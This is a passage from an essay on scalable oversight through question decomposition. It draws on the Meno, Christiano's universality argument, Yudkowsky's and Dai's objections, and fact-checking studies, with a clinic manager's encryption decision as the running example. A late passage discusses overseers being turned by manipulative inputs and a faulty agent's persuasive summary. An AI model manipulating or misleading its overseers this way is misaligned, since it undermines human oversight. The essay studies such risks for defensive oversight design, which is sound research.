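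Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding can grow as the system carries preferences forward, and say they didn't intend the method for safety-critical work. They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised its average score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards from a judge that knew the intended result raised it to 0.559, so a non-expert's reactions alone taught the model little about which questions mattered.

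### Which subquestions suited lay people

People can look up a fact or state their own preference, and either answer keeps its meaning when someone else combines it with other answers. The year a politician joined a council is the same whatever the reason for asking, and a website owner's preference is right because it is theirs. Subquestions didn't help when people had to guess which reply somebody else had preferred, since this meant predicting another person's choice rather than stating their own.

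The science questions failed this test because the pieces still needed an expert. The transcripts failed for a different reason. Most people can understand gardening advice and recognise a suspicious link, but here they needed the whole conversation, or at least a question about the assistant's behaviour. A subquestion therefore has to be easy to answer and also have an answer that bears on the decision.

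The evidence for the failures is stronger than the evidence for the successes. Getting 17 yes-or-no questions wrong is very unlikely to be bad luck, while the gain on lookups was two questions out of 20 and did not reappear in the larger trial. The evidence for a gain on preferences comes almost entirely from simulated users. None of these trials asked people about facts only they knew, such as where the clinic keeps its backup drives, so they probably understate what the manager can contribute.

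They do suggest how the agent should ask. "Where does the clinic keep backups that I can't reach?" should come with an empty answer box, because a manager who sees "none found" already filled in may just agree. When asking whether to keep or delete the old keys, the agent can offer options and a "don't know", but should withhold its recommendation until the manager has answered. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking for a person's judgment before showing them advice, though they haven't tested this.

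## Can every expert question be reduced to pieces a non-expert understands?

In Plato's *Meno*, written about 2,400 years ago, Socrates tries to lead a slave boy who has never learned geometry to the answer to a hard question by asking him only easy ones. He draws a square with sides two feet long and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be, eight square feet instead of four.

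1. The boy doubles the sides to four feet. Socrates has him work out the area, which comes to 16.
2. The boy tries three feet, because the answer must lie between two and four. That gives nine, and he admits that he doesn't know.
3. Socrates puts four copies of the original square together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains four half-squares and the original contains two, so the tilted one has twice the area. The length the boy was looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

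When Socrates first asks how large the tilted square is, the boy says he doesn't understand. Socrates then asks how many halves lie inside it, how many make up the original square, and how many times two goes into four. The boy answers each question and arrives at eight square feet, so splitting the question works, at least for that step.

But the boy never thinks of the diagonal. Left to himself, he might have kept guessing lengths forever, because the right one, 2√2 feet (about 2.83), is not a whole number or a fraction. Socrates supplies the idea, and the boy confirms that it works. Socrates insists that every opinion was the boy's own and concludes that the soul must have known geometry before birth. The scene better supports a more modest claim, that people can check a step they could never have found themselves.

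### Following the steps without learning the idea

Plato has Socrates compare the boy's new opinions to a dream, and say that he would need the same questions many times, in various forms, to understand the matter properly. Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, took 58 adolescents and adults in Argentina through a modern version of the 50 questions. Most made the same mistakes as the boy. When they were then asked to double a square of a different size, 57.1% of the adolescents and 32.4% of the adults failed, according to figures quoted from the study in a blog post, *Socratic method tested* (2011). Those percentages fit 12 of 21 adolescents and 12 of 37 adults, so 24 of the 58 could not apply what they had just worked out.

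The blog post objects that nobody should expect a lasting skill from one session without practice. That is a fair defense of Socrates as a teacher, but an agent with an urgent question also has only one session.

Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman repeated the lesson in a science camp classroom for *Producing or reproducing reasoning?* (2017). Over 40 minutes, 41 teenagers answered 23 of the questions in writing, while a comparison group of 40 did a quiet activity. By the end, 78% of the class could answer the lesson's last question. Only 57% of those students could then solve an almost identical problem on their own, though nobody in the comparison group could.

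| Group | Right answers, problems using the diagonal | Right answers, other area problems |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 11% | 53% |
| Followed the lesson, could not double a new square | 17% | 56% |
| Followed the lesson, could double a new square | 63% | 69% |

The students in the middle row answered a chain of questions and reached the right conclusion, but afterwards they did no better than students who had never had the lesson (the small differences could be chance). That is a failure in a school, but it matters less at the clinic, where the manager has to settle one question about one set of keys and doesn't need to remember the reasoning afterwards.

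A person without the concept is still at a disadvantage when the case differs from what the questions assume. Suppose Socrates had started with a long rectangle and wanted another of the same shape with twice the area. The boy could have counted the halves as before and found twice the area, but the tilted figure would have been a diamond, and someone who only counts halves might never notice that it isn't a rectangle.

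### The argument that every question can be split

Christiano hopes that a large enough team of people could use this kind of splitting to work through any reasoning that works, however complicated. He calls this property universality. The alternative, which he raises in *Towards formalizing universality*, is that some reasoning works even though people fundamentally can't understand it.

His provisional definition compares a team's beliefs with those of some other process, such as an expert computer program, from the standpoint of an observer. The team's beliefs "dominate" the program's if, for every bounded quantity X:

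E[X | Φ] = E[E_team[X] | Φ]

Here E is the observer's expectation, E_team is the team's, and Φ is any reasonably simple information about the team's and the program's beliefs. If the team dominates the program, the observer adopts the team's expectation even after learning what the program believes. For example, if the team puts the chance that a backup needs the old keys at 20% and the program's estimate is 70%, the observer also says 20%, because the team has already taken account of all the program's information. A way of organising teams is universal if it lets a team dominate any program, ideally with only slightly more computing power than the program has.

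The argument that teams could reduce every expert question to pieces a non-expert understands starts from the premise that people reliably answer questions below some level of difficulty. Hardly anyone disputes this, though the level varies by person and subject.

Every question above the floor has to split into strictly simpler ones. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano lists this as something he still needs to establish for a plan to protect a group of people from inputs that would lead any one of them astray. If difficulty comes in whole-number levels, a question at level 12 splits into questions at level 11 or below, those split again, and everything reaches the floor after at most 12 rounds. If even one piece can be as hard as the original, the process may never end. The fall in accuracy on graduate-level science questions is what one would expect if some questions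 can't be split into strictly simpler ones, but a poor choice of pieces could also have caused it.

Somebody then has to combine the answers correctly. This is another question, and answering it may require the concept that the split was supposed to avoid. The boy could count four halves and two halves, but he also had to see that comparing them answered the original question.

The last premise deals most directly with missing knowledge. When an answer depends on a method the team doesn't understand, the team must be able to learn from evidence whether to trust the method. One of Christiano's examples is a program that relies on the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. A team that has never heard of the rule can work out how well it would have predicted past cases and apply Bayes' theorem. If they start by giving the rule a 1% chance, and the record is 1,000 times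 more likely if the rule is true than if it is false, its probability rises to about 91%, and they can use it without knowing why Bob twitches.

A method's good record is less helpful when nobody can interpret its inner workings. Christiano imagines a forecasting program that fills in a large table of numbers by solving an optimisation problem, then reads its forecast from one cell. Accurate past forecasts can justify trust in that cell. The other cells may also contain accurate information about the world, but the team would have to work out what each one refers to. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about much of the argument but much more worried about opaque methods that "just work".

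Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as having an intuitive understanding of them far beyond any human's. No expert could break that understanding into steps for a lay person, because no expert has it. A lay person could still compare AlphaFold's past predictions with the shapes that laboratories later measured. They would then be asking how often AlphaFold has been right instead of why a particular prediction is right. That question is easier to answer, but less useful when the new protein is unlike the earlier ones.

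### Carrying out a step and judging it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the whole approach in 2018. He described copies of a bright person who knows only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then has to stop. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Acceleration is a good metaphor for a second derivative, one of the ideas involved, but Yudkowsky knew of no metaphor that would let people without calculus understand the whole method well enough to use it in a design. He thought such people would be very unlikely to come up with that metaphor themselves.

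Yudkowsky accepted that such people could carry out the steps. Anyone who can follow simple rules can run any computer program on paper, given enough time, so in one sense every question a computer can answer already splits into pieces that non-experts can handle. He compared people working this way to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer, whose opinions have no effect on what the computer does. Similarly, if nobody in the group understands the method, nobody can tell whether the group is using it for good or ill, and the members' good intentions don't carry over to the result.

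This distinction matters when the purpose is to get a person's approval. The clinic's agent could turn its entire check of the encryption into additions for the manager to do by hand. The manager could get every sum right and still not know whether the plan was safe.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can jointly carry out a harmful computation. He wanted to make the group more capable without allowing such computations, but acknowledged that he had not yet shown how. He expected that even people who each had only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and thought they could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos might do well, but was not sure that people of below-average ability, living for one day each, would ever invent the wheel.

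Christiano described this as a disagreement about whether thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Neither gave an argument that should change the other's mind much. Yudkowsky's example makes the premise about strictly simpler questions look doubtful, since a person seems either to understand calculus or not. But people who didn't already understand calculus did invent it, over many lifetimes and largely through written notes. They each had much more than a day to work on it, while the clinic's manager has one evening.

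### Skills that nobody can put into words

Unlike calculus, some expert knowledge isn't in textbooks because it is tacit, meaning that experts use it without being able to state it. Wei Dai gives the example of a translator in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Translators can apply much of what they know only when they read a whole sentence in context, so they can't use that knowledge if they are asked about each word separately. They can't write it down as rules for others either. A team working from the separate words would translate too literally and often wouldn't realise it, because people with a shallow grasp of a language can't easily tell when a sentence is ambiguous. Similarly, it would be hard to replace a nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse, but can't say what has changed, with a checklist.

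Dai thinks the same is true of helping people. Working out what someone means by a request, and what they would object to, takes knowledge of human beings that nobody can fully spell out. A team that split a request into small enough pieces might lose that knowledge too.

Christiano proposes to break tasks down even though this leaves what he calls an "impoverished overseer" with only some of the original person's abilities. The team can make up for the lost abilities by learning from outside sources, including human experts. Dai replied that the people in the tree would then contribute little beyond following literal instructions, so a model might as well learn from those sources directly.

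William Saunders suggested that researchers could spend a long time working out how to spot ambiguities and then train the people in the tree to do it. Dai thought this sounded like giving them an algorithm and using them as "human transistors". Christiano answered that people can follow much richer instructions than a programmer can write, even when they see only a little at a time. Repeated rounds of training could also turn a procedure that works but is far too slow into a practical one. He agreed that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguities at first, but hoped it would improve as the system grew.

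All these replies rely on outside expertise, from a reference work, an expert or a trainer. None of them shows how to translate well by breaking the task into pieces that need no feel for the language. Relying on outside expertise works well for a clinic that can phone its IT supplier, but then an expert is answering the question.

### If ordinary thinking already works by subproblems

Rafael Harth begins his series of essays on factored cognition by arguing that nearly all sustained thought consists of producing and solving subproblems. Most people can't see at once that 12 × 17 is 204, so they work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. This seems to favour Christiano's view, because if experts also think this way, splitting a question is similar to what they already do.

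But experts don't write out the tree in advance. Each answer improves their understanding, which helps them find a better next question. In Harth's rough model, every answer adds a fixed fraction c of what the person already understands, so after t questions:

understanding = starting understanding × (1 + c)^t

If someone in a question tree has time for ten subquestions and each answer doubles their understanding (c = 1), they finish with 1,024 times what they started with. Someone thinking alone might gain only 0.1% from each passing question (c = 0.001), but would overtake the first person after about 6,900 questions and could keep going for years. Harth acknowledges that real progress is far less regular, but the model explains why a few excellent answers might not make up for a long time spent with a problem.

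The person in the tree could ask for help choosing subquestions, but Harth suspects that finding the best ones is about as hard as solving the problem. A written answer also can't teach a skill that takes many examples to learn. Harth therefore gave an 85% chance that Ought would never demonstrate anything like solving a textbook's hardest exercise with people who didn't know the material and had at most 30 minutes each. Harth would have said 50 to 60% before writing the essays.

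In the comments on *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth asked Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, whether the training method could still work even if nobody ever managed a demonstration like the textbook test. Shah thought it could, and he didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard exercises without additional tricks. Ought probably hadn't expected this either, since it had talked from early on about much larger trees, with software doing some of the splitting and reusing earlier answers. Shah thought Ought chose very hard tasks because success would support a case for safety, not because failure would show that factored cognition can't work.

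The textbook test is therefore a poor way to settle the dispute. Success would be strong evidence that expert questions can be reduced, but both Harth and Shah thought failure more likely, and failure would not rule out that larger trees could work.

Harth was more optimistic about debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, and gave an ideal version roughly a 60% chance of working. The debaters already understand the problem, so the judge doesn't have to discover the right questions. To illustrate this, Harth divides a university-level proof in linear algebra into seven claims, of which the judge has to check only the one that the opposing debater disputes. One of the claims includes no specialist ideas at all:

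λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾

Anyone who remembers school algebra can multiply out the right-hand side without knowing what λ stands for in the proof. They can't check two of the other claims until someone explains a concept from linear algebra. So even with an ideal split, whether a lay judge can settle the argument depends on which claim is in dispute.

### When a question tree becomes a course

When a person lacks a concept, the agent can explain it, and it can do so through questions, as Socrates did. The purpose of these questions is for the person to learn by answering them, and the later ones make sense only to someone who has worked through the earlier ones. This differs from splitting a question, where each answer is used to answer the question above it in the tree, and somebody else could take the next subquestion.

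One way to tell whether a tree is splitting a question or teaching the person who answers it is to imagine replacing that person halfway. The newcomer gets the next subquestion and the written answers it depends on, with no more time than anyone else. If they can answer it, the tree is still splitting the question. If they would first have to work through the earlier subquestions, the tree has become a course. A newcomer could have taken over from the boy near the end, since the drawing and the area of each half-square are enough to reach eight. In Ought's programming relay, a new player took over every ten minutes, and some spent their whole turn reading.

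Teaching may still be the right choice, but it is slow and uncertain. The one-to-one lesson by Goldin and colleagues took more than 20 minutes and covered one idea about squares. If the clinic's manager needs to learn three or four ideas about encryption before ten o'clock, they will probably miss at least one, and nobody will be able to tell which from their correct answers along the way.

Goldin and colleagues recommend testing understanding with one new problem right after the lesson. The agent could ask the manager, "Suppose a drive opens only when the old keys are switched on. Could we delete them?" A manager who says yes has followed the explanation without understanding what the keys do.

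The agent can often avoid the concept by finding a test whose result anyone can recognise, as question B2 does with the backup drives. A newcomer could carry out that test just as well as the manager could, but someone who understands encryption still has to design it, as Socrates had to draw the diagonal.

### How much of this matters for one decision

Universality concerns every question that any reasoning could answer, but the clinic has only one question, and its agent already understands encryption. The manager only has to supply what the agent lacks, such as the location of the backup drives and a decision about risk. Locating the drives doesn't require technical knowledge like calculus. If Yudkowsky is right, the method fails for the clinic only on subquestions that require a non-expert to judge the agent's technical reasoning, and the agent should send those elsewhere anyway.

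The dispute becomes important if the manager has nobody else to ask. The manager must then either trust the agent on the technical points or judge them with very limited knowledge. Christiano defended that kind of judgment with an example. He thought people should be fairly reassured if he could convince them that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to turn out well, even though a chemist might foresee a chemical accident. That may be reasonable when the worry is about AI systems in general, but it doesn't help the clinic much, because the accident it needs to avoid is one that an encryption expert would foresee. Christiano himself suspected that needing such an argument was a sign of a flaw in his definition.

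Dai's point about translators also applies to the manager, who is the expert on the clinic. The manager may feel uneasy about the plan because the contractor left on bad terms, or because something always goes wrong at the end of the month, and none of the eight leaf questions would bring that to mind. The agent should therefore ask at least one question it hasn't split. It can describe the whole plan in everyday words and ask whether anything about it bothers them.

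## What is lost when the context is divided?

The clinic's manager could understand every subquestion, answer all of them correctly, and still make the wrong decision. This can happen when two facts matter only in combination but belong to separate subquestions, or when an important fact belongs to none of them. Much fact-checking software has a similar weakness because it splits a text into single claims and checks each one separately. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers for determining when splitting a claim this way preserves its truth.

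### When the rest of the text cancels a quotation

Many claims in the film-review experiment had a structure that Ought describes with two probabilities:

P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Here S is a false claim, q is a short quotation from the review, and t is the full review. Someone who reads only the quotation should think the claim is probably true, but someone who reads the full review should think it very unlikely.

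One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college. The expert rebutting the claim was limited to quotations of about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough to correct such an impression, but in other cases the correction was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

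Checking the quotations for accuracy doesn't help, because they are genuine. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls content misleading when it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. The problem is smaller for arithmetic claims. *SoK* describes a system that checks financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them.

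At the clinic, the agent might find a message from the contractor that begins, "We stopped using the storeroom drives in March." The agent asks the manager whether this is true, and the manager correctly says yes. But according to the next sentence of the message, the records from before March exist only on those drives. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines what groups of models forget when they discuss news articles, likewise notes that even when many facts survive, losing a caveat or condition can make them misleading.

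### Evidence that no single passage carries

A reviewer can make it clear that a film is good without saying so. In one review from Ought's experiment, a paragraph describes the troubles of a character named Ruth, who deals with an old racist at work, gets stuck behind a truck that belches smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. Ought points out that no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. Someone arguing correctly that the film is good would therefore have a weak case if they could use only short quotations from the paragraph.

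Dividing the context can lose evidence that is weak in each sentence but strong in total. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten sentences is 1.3 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One sentence raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 57%. If the sentences are independent of each other once the truth of the claim is known, all ten raise it to about 93%, because 1.3¹⁰ is about 13.8. But ten people who each see one sentence will all report that it proves very little. To combine their evidence, each person has to report the ratio of 1.3, and someone has to multiply the ratios. If every sentence must be convincing on its own, the claim will be rejected.

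Multiplying the answers to subquestions can't recover evidence that comes only from connecting two facts. Suppose the manager says that the contractor left on a Friday, and the agent's logs show that a backup ran under the contractor's account that Sunday. Neither fact is alarming by itself, but together they suggest that someone still has access, or that an automatic backup still depends on the contractor's copy of the keys.

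Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly piece-by-piece checking handles such connections. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them with the same events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The rewritten version has Amy go out with John first, which seems to provoke Mike's violence.

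The researchers then measured how often a checker scored a true summary higher than a false one, where guessing would give 50%. A method that used GPT-4o-mini to check one fact at a time scored 50.5%. The same model scored 64.2% when it read the whole summary, ranging from 68.8% on the most shuffled summaries to 58.6% on the least shuffled. A newer model would probably do better with the whole summary, but it couldn't do much better with the separate facts, because they no longer include the order of events. Zheng and colleagues improved on earlier piecewise methods by more than 8% by also checking the order, but this works only for the kinds of connection that somebody has thought to check.

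### What every piece leaves out

In eight of the nine film-review trees that wrongly passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. This is hard to notice for a judge who sees only one piece of the text. Suppose there are eight pieces, and an important fact appears either in one of them or nowhere. A judge with a randomly chosen piece will fail to see the fact seven times out of eight if it appears in one piece, and every time if it appears nowhere. Not seeing it therefore favours "nowhere" by a ratio of only 8 to 7, which would raise a 10% suspicion that the fact is missing to about 11%.

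Ought researcher William Saunders gives the example of an agent that could split "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Both subquestions seem sensible, but the agent would then act on its own approximate picture of the user's values, and neither subquestion covers whether the user would object.

Somebody who sees everything has a better chance of noticing a gap, but language models have been surprisingly bad at noticing gaps even when they see everything. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false reports. Three of the models also had to find inserted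 lines, and each scored at least 86%. The researchers suspect that a gap gives the model nothing to attend to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

The weakness persists in later models. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made flawed copies of complete notes, then had models score each note against the transcript. Across eight judge setups, the flawed copy got the lower score 79–94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when something had been left out. Guessing would give 50%. Neither changing the instructions nor taking a vote produced useful detection of omissions.

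The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. Another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, so both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox works for a company, Composo, and the flawed notes were artificial, but these limitations are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

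This remedy also splits a question, but it starts from the transcript instead of the note. Checking the note for every fact in the transcript can reveal omissions that checking the note's own sentences can't. Similarly, the clinic's agent could start from the clinic's use of old records instead of its own plan. It could ask the manager to list everything the clinic uses them for during a year, such as vaccination reminders, requests from patients and the insurer's audit, and then check whether each would still work without the old keys.

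People may not share this blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians who reviewed AI-written notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. But physicians know what a medical note should contain. The manager can help complete the first list because they know what the clinic does in a year, but they can't help with the second because they don't know what a plan for changing encryption keys should contain.

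### Two tolerable losses that are intolerable together

Suppose the agent has to start work while the clinic is still open, which means restarting a server that also runs the telephones. The agent asks whether the clinic could manage an evening without computers. The manager says yes, because staff can phone the pharmacy to check what medicines a patient takes. The agent then asks whether the clinic could manage an evening without telephones. The manager says yes again, because patients can send messages through the website. Each answer is right on its own, but with both systems off, staff can't look anything up and patients can't reach anyone.

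The manager might put the cost of each situation as follows:

| | Telephones working | Telephones off |
|---|---|---|
| Computers working | £0 | £200 |
| Computers off | £300 | £2,000 |

If the clinic would accept a cost of up to £600, it can bear either loss alone. An agent that adds the two separate answers gets £500 and goes ahead, although the real cost is £2,000. The other £1,500 comes from the two losses occurring together, which neither question covered.

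Decision theorists have worked out when separate answers are enough. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the condition in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). They call a group of attributes preferentially independent of the others if a person's preferences among different levels of that group stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. If this holds for every possible group, and there are at least three attributes, then under some technical conditions a sum represents the person's preferences:

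v(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Each term depends on one attribute, so the agent could ask about the attributes separately and add the results.

The clinic's attributes are hours without computers, hours without telephones, and money. Suppose somebody offers the manager £1,000 to go without telephones for the evening. The manager should accept if the computers are working, because losing the telephones would then cost only £200, but should refuse if the computers are off, because losing the telephones as well would cost another £1,700. The preference between telephones and money depends on the computers, so the condition fails. The agent wouldn't discover this by asking whether the manager prefers to have working telephones, since the answer is yes in either case.

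Preferential independence applies to outcomes that are certain. For a choice between risks, such as whether to keep the old keys or delete them, adding separate scores requires a stronger condition.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Eight possible problems form 28 pairs and 247 combinations of two or more. It is much easier to describe the evening as it would happen: "From seven until nine, the computers and the telephones will both be off. Can the clinic manage?" The manager can answer this without hearing about attributes or independence.

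### Making each piece stand on its own

Some context is lost through careless wording, which is easier to repair. Researchers in automated fact-checking use the term "decontextualization" for rewriting a statement so that it keeps its meaning outside the original text. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" becomes "In the US, all taxes must be paid by April 15." The clinic's leaf questions should be self-contained in the same way.

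Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose that a statement rewritten to stand alone should keep the meaning it had in context and add as little information as possible. Their example is a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. More than one Ann Jansson exists, so a checker needs to know that the text is about the Swedish footballer. If the claim also includes her birthday and her club, the checker has to confirm those details too, and may reject a true claim because a source doesn't mention them.

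The researchers tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a human's label and relied on evidence about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct overall | Correct on supported claims | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Context added cautiously | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
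| Context added freely | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Every rewriting method helped, but the checker still got most of the unsupported claims wrong. Adding context to a claim can also bring in extra details that could make a checker reject it even though its main point is supported. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett judged that 1.7% of cautiously rewritten claims and 9.6% of freely rewritten ones had such details.

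Models have become fairly good at this part of the work. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, includes a hand check of 120 passages that a model had split into claims. Eleven had problems, mostly minor ones. Five slightly changed the meaning, and only two left a reference unclear. Correcting the problems barely changed the scores.

Pieces that each make sense alone may still lack the words that connected them, such as "because", "unless" or "more than". *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examined cases in which a checker judged a whole text correctly but got it wrong after the text was split. The causes included missing logical relationships, missing details, vague references, needless repetition and changes of meaning. For instance, splitting a passage about a Russian fighter aircraft produced the piece "One factor is its performance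 in combat situations", which omits what the performance is a factor in.

They also compared three checking models on whole and split texts. From weakest to strongest, the models were AlignScore, MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini. Each score below is the average of a model's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing would give 50.

| Text | Checker | Whole | Split into single facts |
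|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| Answers from ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Answers from ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 57.9 |

Splitting answers into pieces helped the weak checker a little and hurt the strong one, GPT-4o-mini, considerably. When a model reviewed the pieces for the listed errors and corrected them, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above its score on whole answers. Much of the loss therefore came from errors in the pieces, so an agent should reread its subquestions before sending them.

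Other research also gives little reason to split as finely as possible. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, but cost two to four times as much for typical claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers don't do best on the smallest pieces. Pieces can also be too large. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring error was failing to split a statement with several parts, then accepting all of it on evidence for only some of them.

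### Giving people an outline of the whole

Researchers who divide work among paid strangers online have tried to give each person a sense of the whole without making them go through all of it. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) asked people to rate the importance of each scene in a 4,193-word detective story and a 104-minute film.

In the story, two police officers touch a man in a burning flat. One says his skin was warm, and the other says he was cold and already dead. Their superiors suspect a lie. But the first officer had just been handling snow and the second had been touching a hot wall, so the same skin felt warm to one and cold to the other. Someone who reads only the scene with the snow can't know that the snow solves the case.

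In Verroios and Bernstein's method, workers first summarise a few neighbouring scenes, and others combine the summaries until one covers the whole story. A second group then works back down from that summary, rating the parts at each level with the summaries above them in view. The researchers compared this with three alternatives, in which workers saw only four consecutive scenes, saw four scenes and the overall summary, or read or watched everything. Experienced reviewers provided the reference ranking.

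When the task was to pick eight or fewer important scenes from the film, the full method improved the choices by 200–300% over seeing only four scenes. For the story, the improvement averaged about 50%. The overall summary alone worked about as well as the full method for the story, but clearly worse for the film, because a one-paragraph summary left out too much of the plot.

| What workers saw | Cost, story | Cost, film |
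|---|---|---|
| Four scenes only | $22 | $60 |
| Summaries at every level | $70 | $210 |
| Everything | $40 | $80 |

Having people read or watch everything cost less than building the summaries, and the ratings were about as good or slightly better. Building summaries is worthwhile only when the material is too long for one person to read or watch. The clinic's plan fits on a page, so the manager can read it all.

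An outline of the whole can also help people correct mistakes in the parts. In a second experiment, workers searched a grid of 462,400 words for patterns that together formed a picture of a tennis player. Their first attempt lost most of the racket and torso. After workers saw this rough picture and used it to judge which parts mattered, the racket and torso became much clearer.

Some questions need less shared context. The Knowledge Accelerator, which Nathan Hahn, Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2016, had many people each contribute a small part of an article on a question such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. Readers rated the articles close to or above those from reputable, carefully edited sources. But a reader can try one way of clearing a drain without knowing the others, so the article's parts depend little on each other. An investigation is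 harder to divide. Li and North studied 325 online workers who tried to uncover a fictional terrorist plot in small steps, and focused on how one worker's mistakes affect later steps. They note that most systems of this kind still need experts to step in.

### How much should the manager see?

Showing the root question beside every subquestion takes almost no effort and lets the manager notice that nobody has asked about the insurer, though it risks biasing the answers. But it can't restore the sentence that followed a quotation in the source.

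To supply missing sentences, the agent can attach the original message or log. A link alone is weak protection, because the manager will open it only if something seems wrong, and the quotations about the activists looked clear. The agent should show the surrounding paragraph and link to the rest. It should also choose a source for each subquestion. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved checking only when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every piece helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

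Neither measure shows that the computers and telephones will be off at the same time. To see that, the manager needs to look at the whole plan at the end, with all the answers in place and an hour-by-hour description of the evening. This may also help them spot a pattern or a gap, although nobody seems to have tested how often a non-expert would.

People could also be safer seeing as little as possible, because anything they read could manipulate them. Saunders distinguishes two versions of Christiano's proposal on this basis. In high-bandwidth oversight, each person has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever they can. In low-bandwidth oversight, each person reads only inputs from a small fixed set and passes other information along unread.

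An input such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could turn a person against the system's purpose, and they could then pass it on to others. If there are few enough possible inputs, researchers can check the person's response to them in advance. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ is the number of possible two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ is 100 times the number of possible seven-word phrases.

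Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach when he realised that it relied on the low-bandwidth version. As Dai argued about translators, people know many things that they can apply only when they see a whole task, rather than two words at a time. With inputs this small, a table of prepared answers could replace the person, so somebody would have to work out in advance how to do all the reasoning explicitly.

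Christiano replied with a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows, and the judge can't see the picture. One player says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with a claim about two lines that meet at an angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. The game suggests that a judge can settle a question about a whole by examining very small pieces, if somebody who sees the whole chooses them. But unlike the pixels, which are all in the picture, some of the facts about the clinic are known only to the manager.

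The case for narrow context is weaker at the clinic than in a system with millions of helpers, because the clinic has only one manager, who has nobody to pass a bad argument on to. But a forged note in the contractor's folder, or a persuasive summary from a faulty agent, could still influence a manager who reads everything before answering. The manager can answer some subquestions without that material. When they test a backup drive, for example, the result is "record", "error" or "no drive", and knowing the agent's reasons wouldn't make it more accurate. When deciding whether to keep the old keys, though, the manager can't weigh the risks without knowing what is at stake.

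If only one person is available, the agent can still separate the two stages in time. It can first ask the factual subquestions with little context and record the answers, then show the manager the whole plan. If the manager wants to change an answer after seeing the plan, the agent should ask why before doing anything permanent. The manager may have noticed a connection they couldn't see from the subquestions, or the plan's wording may have led them to doubt something they saw for themselves in the storeroom.

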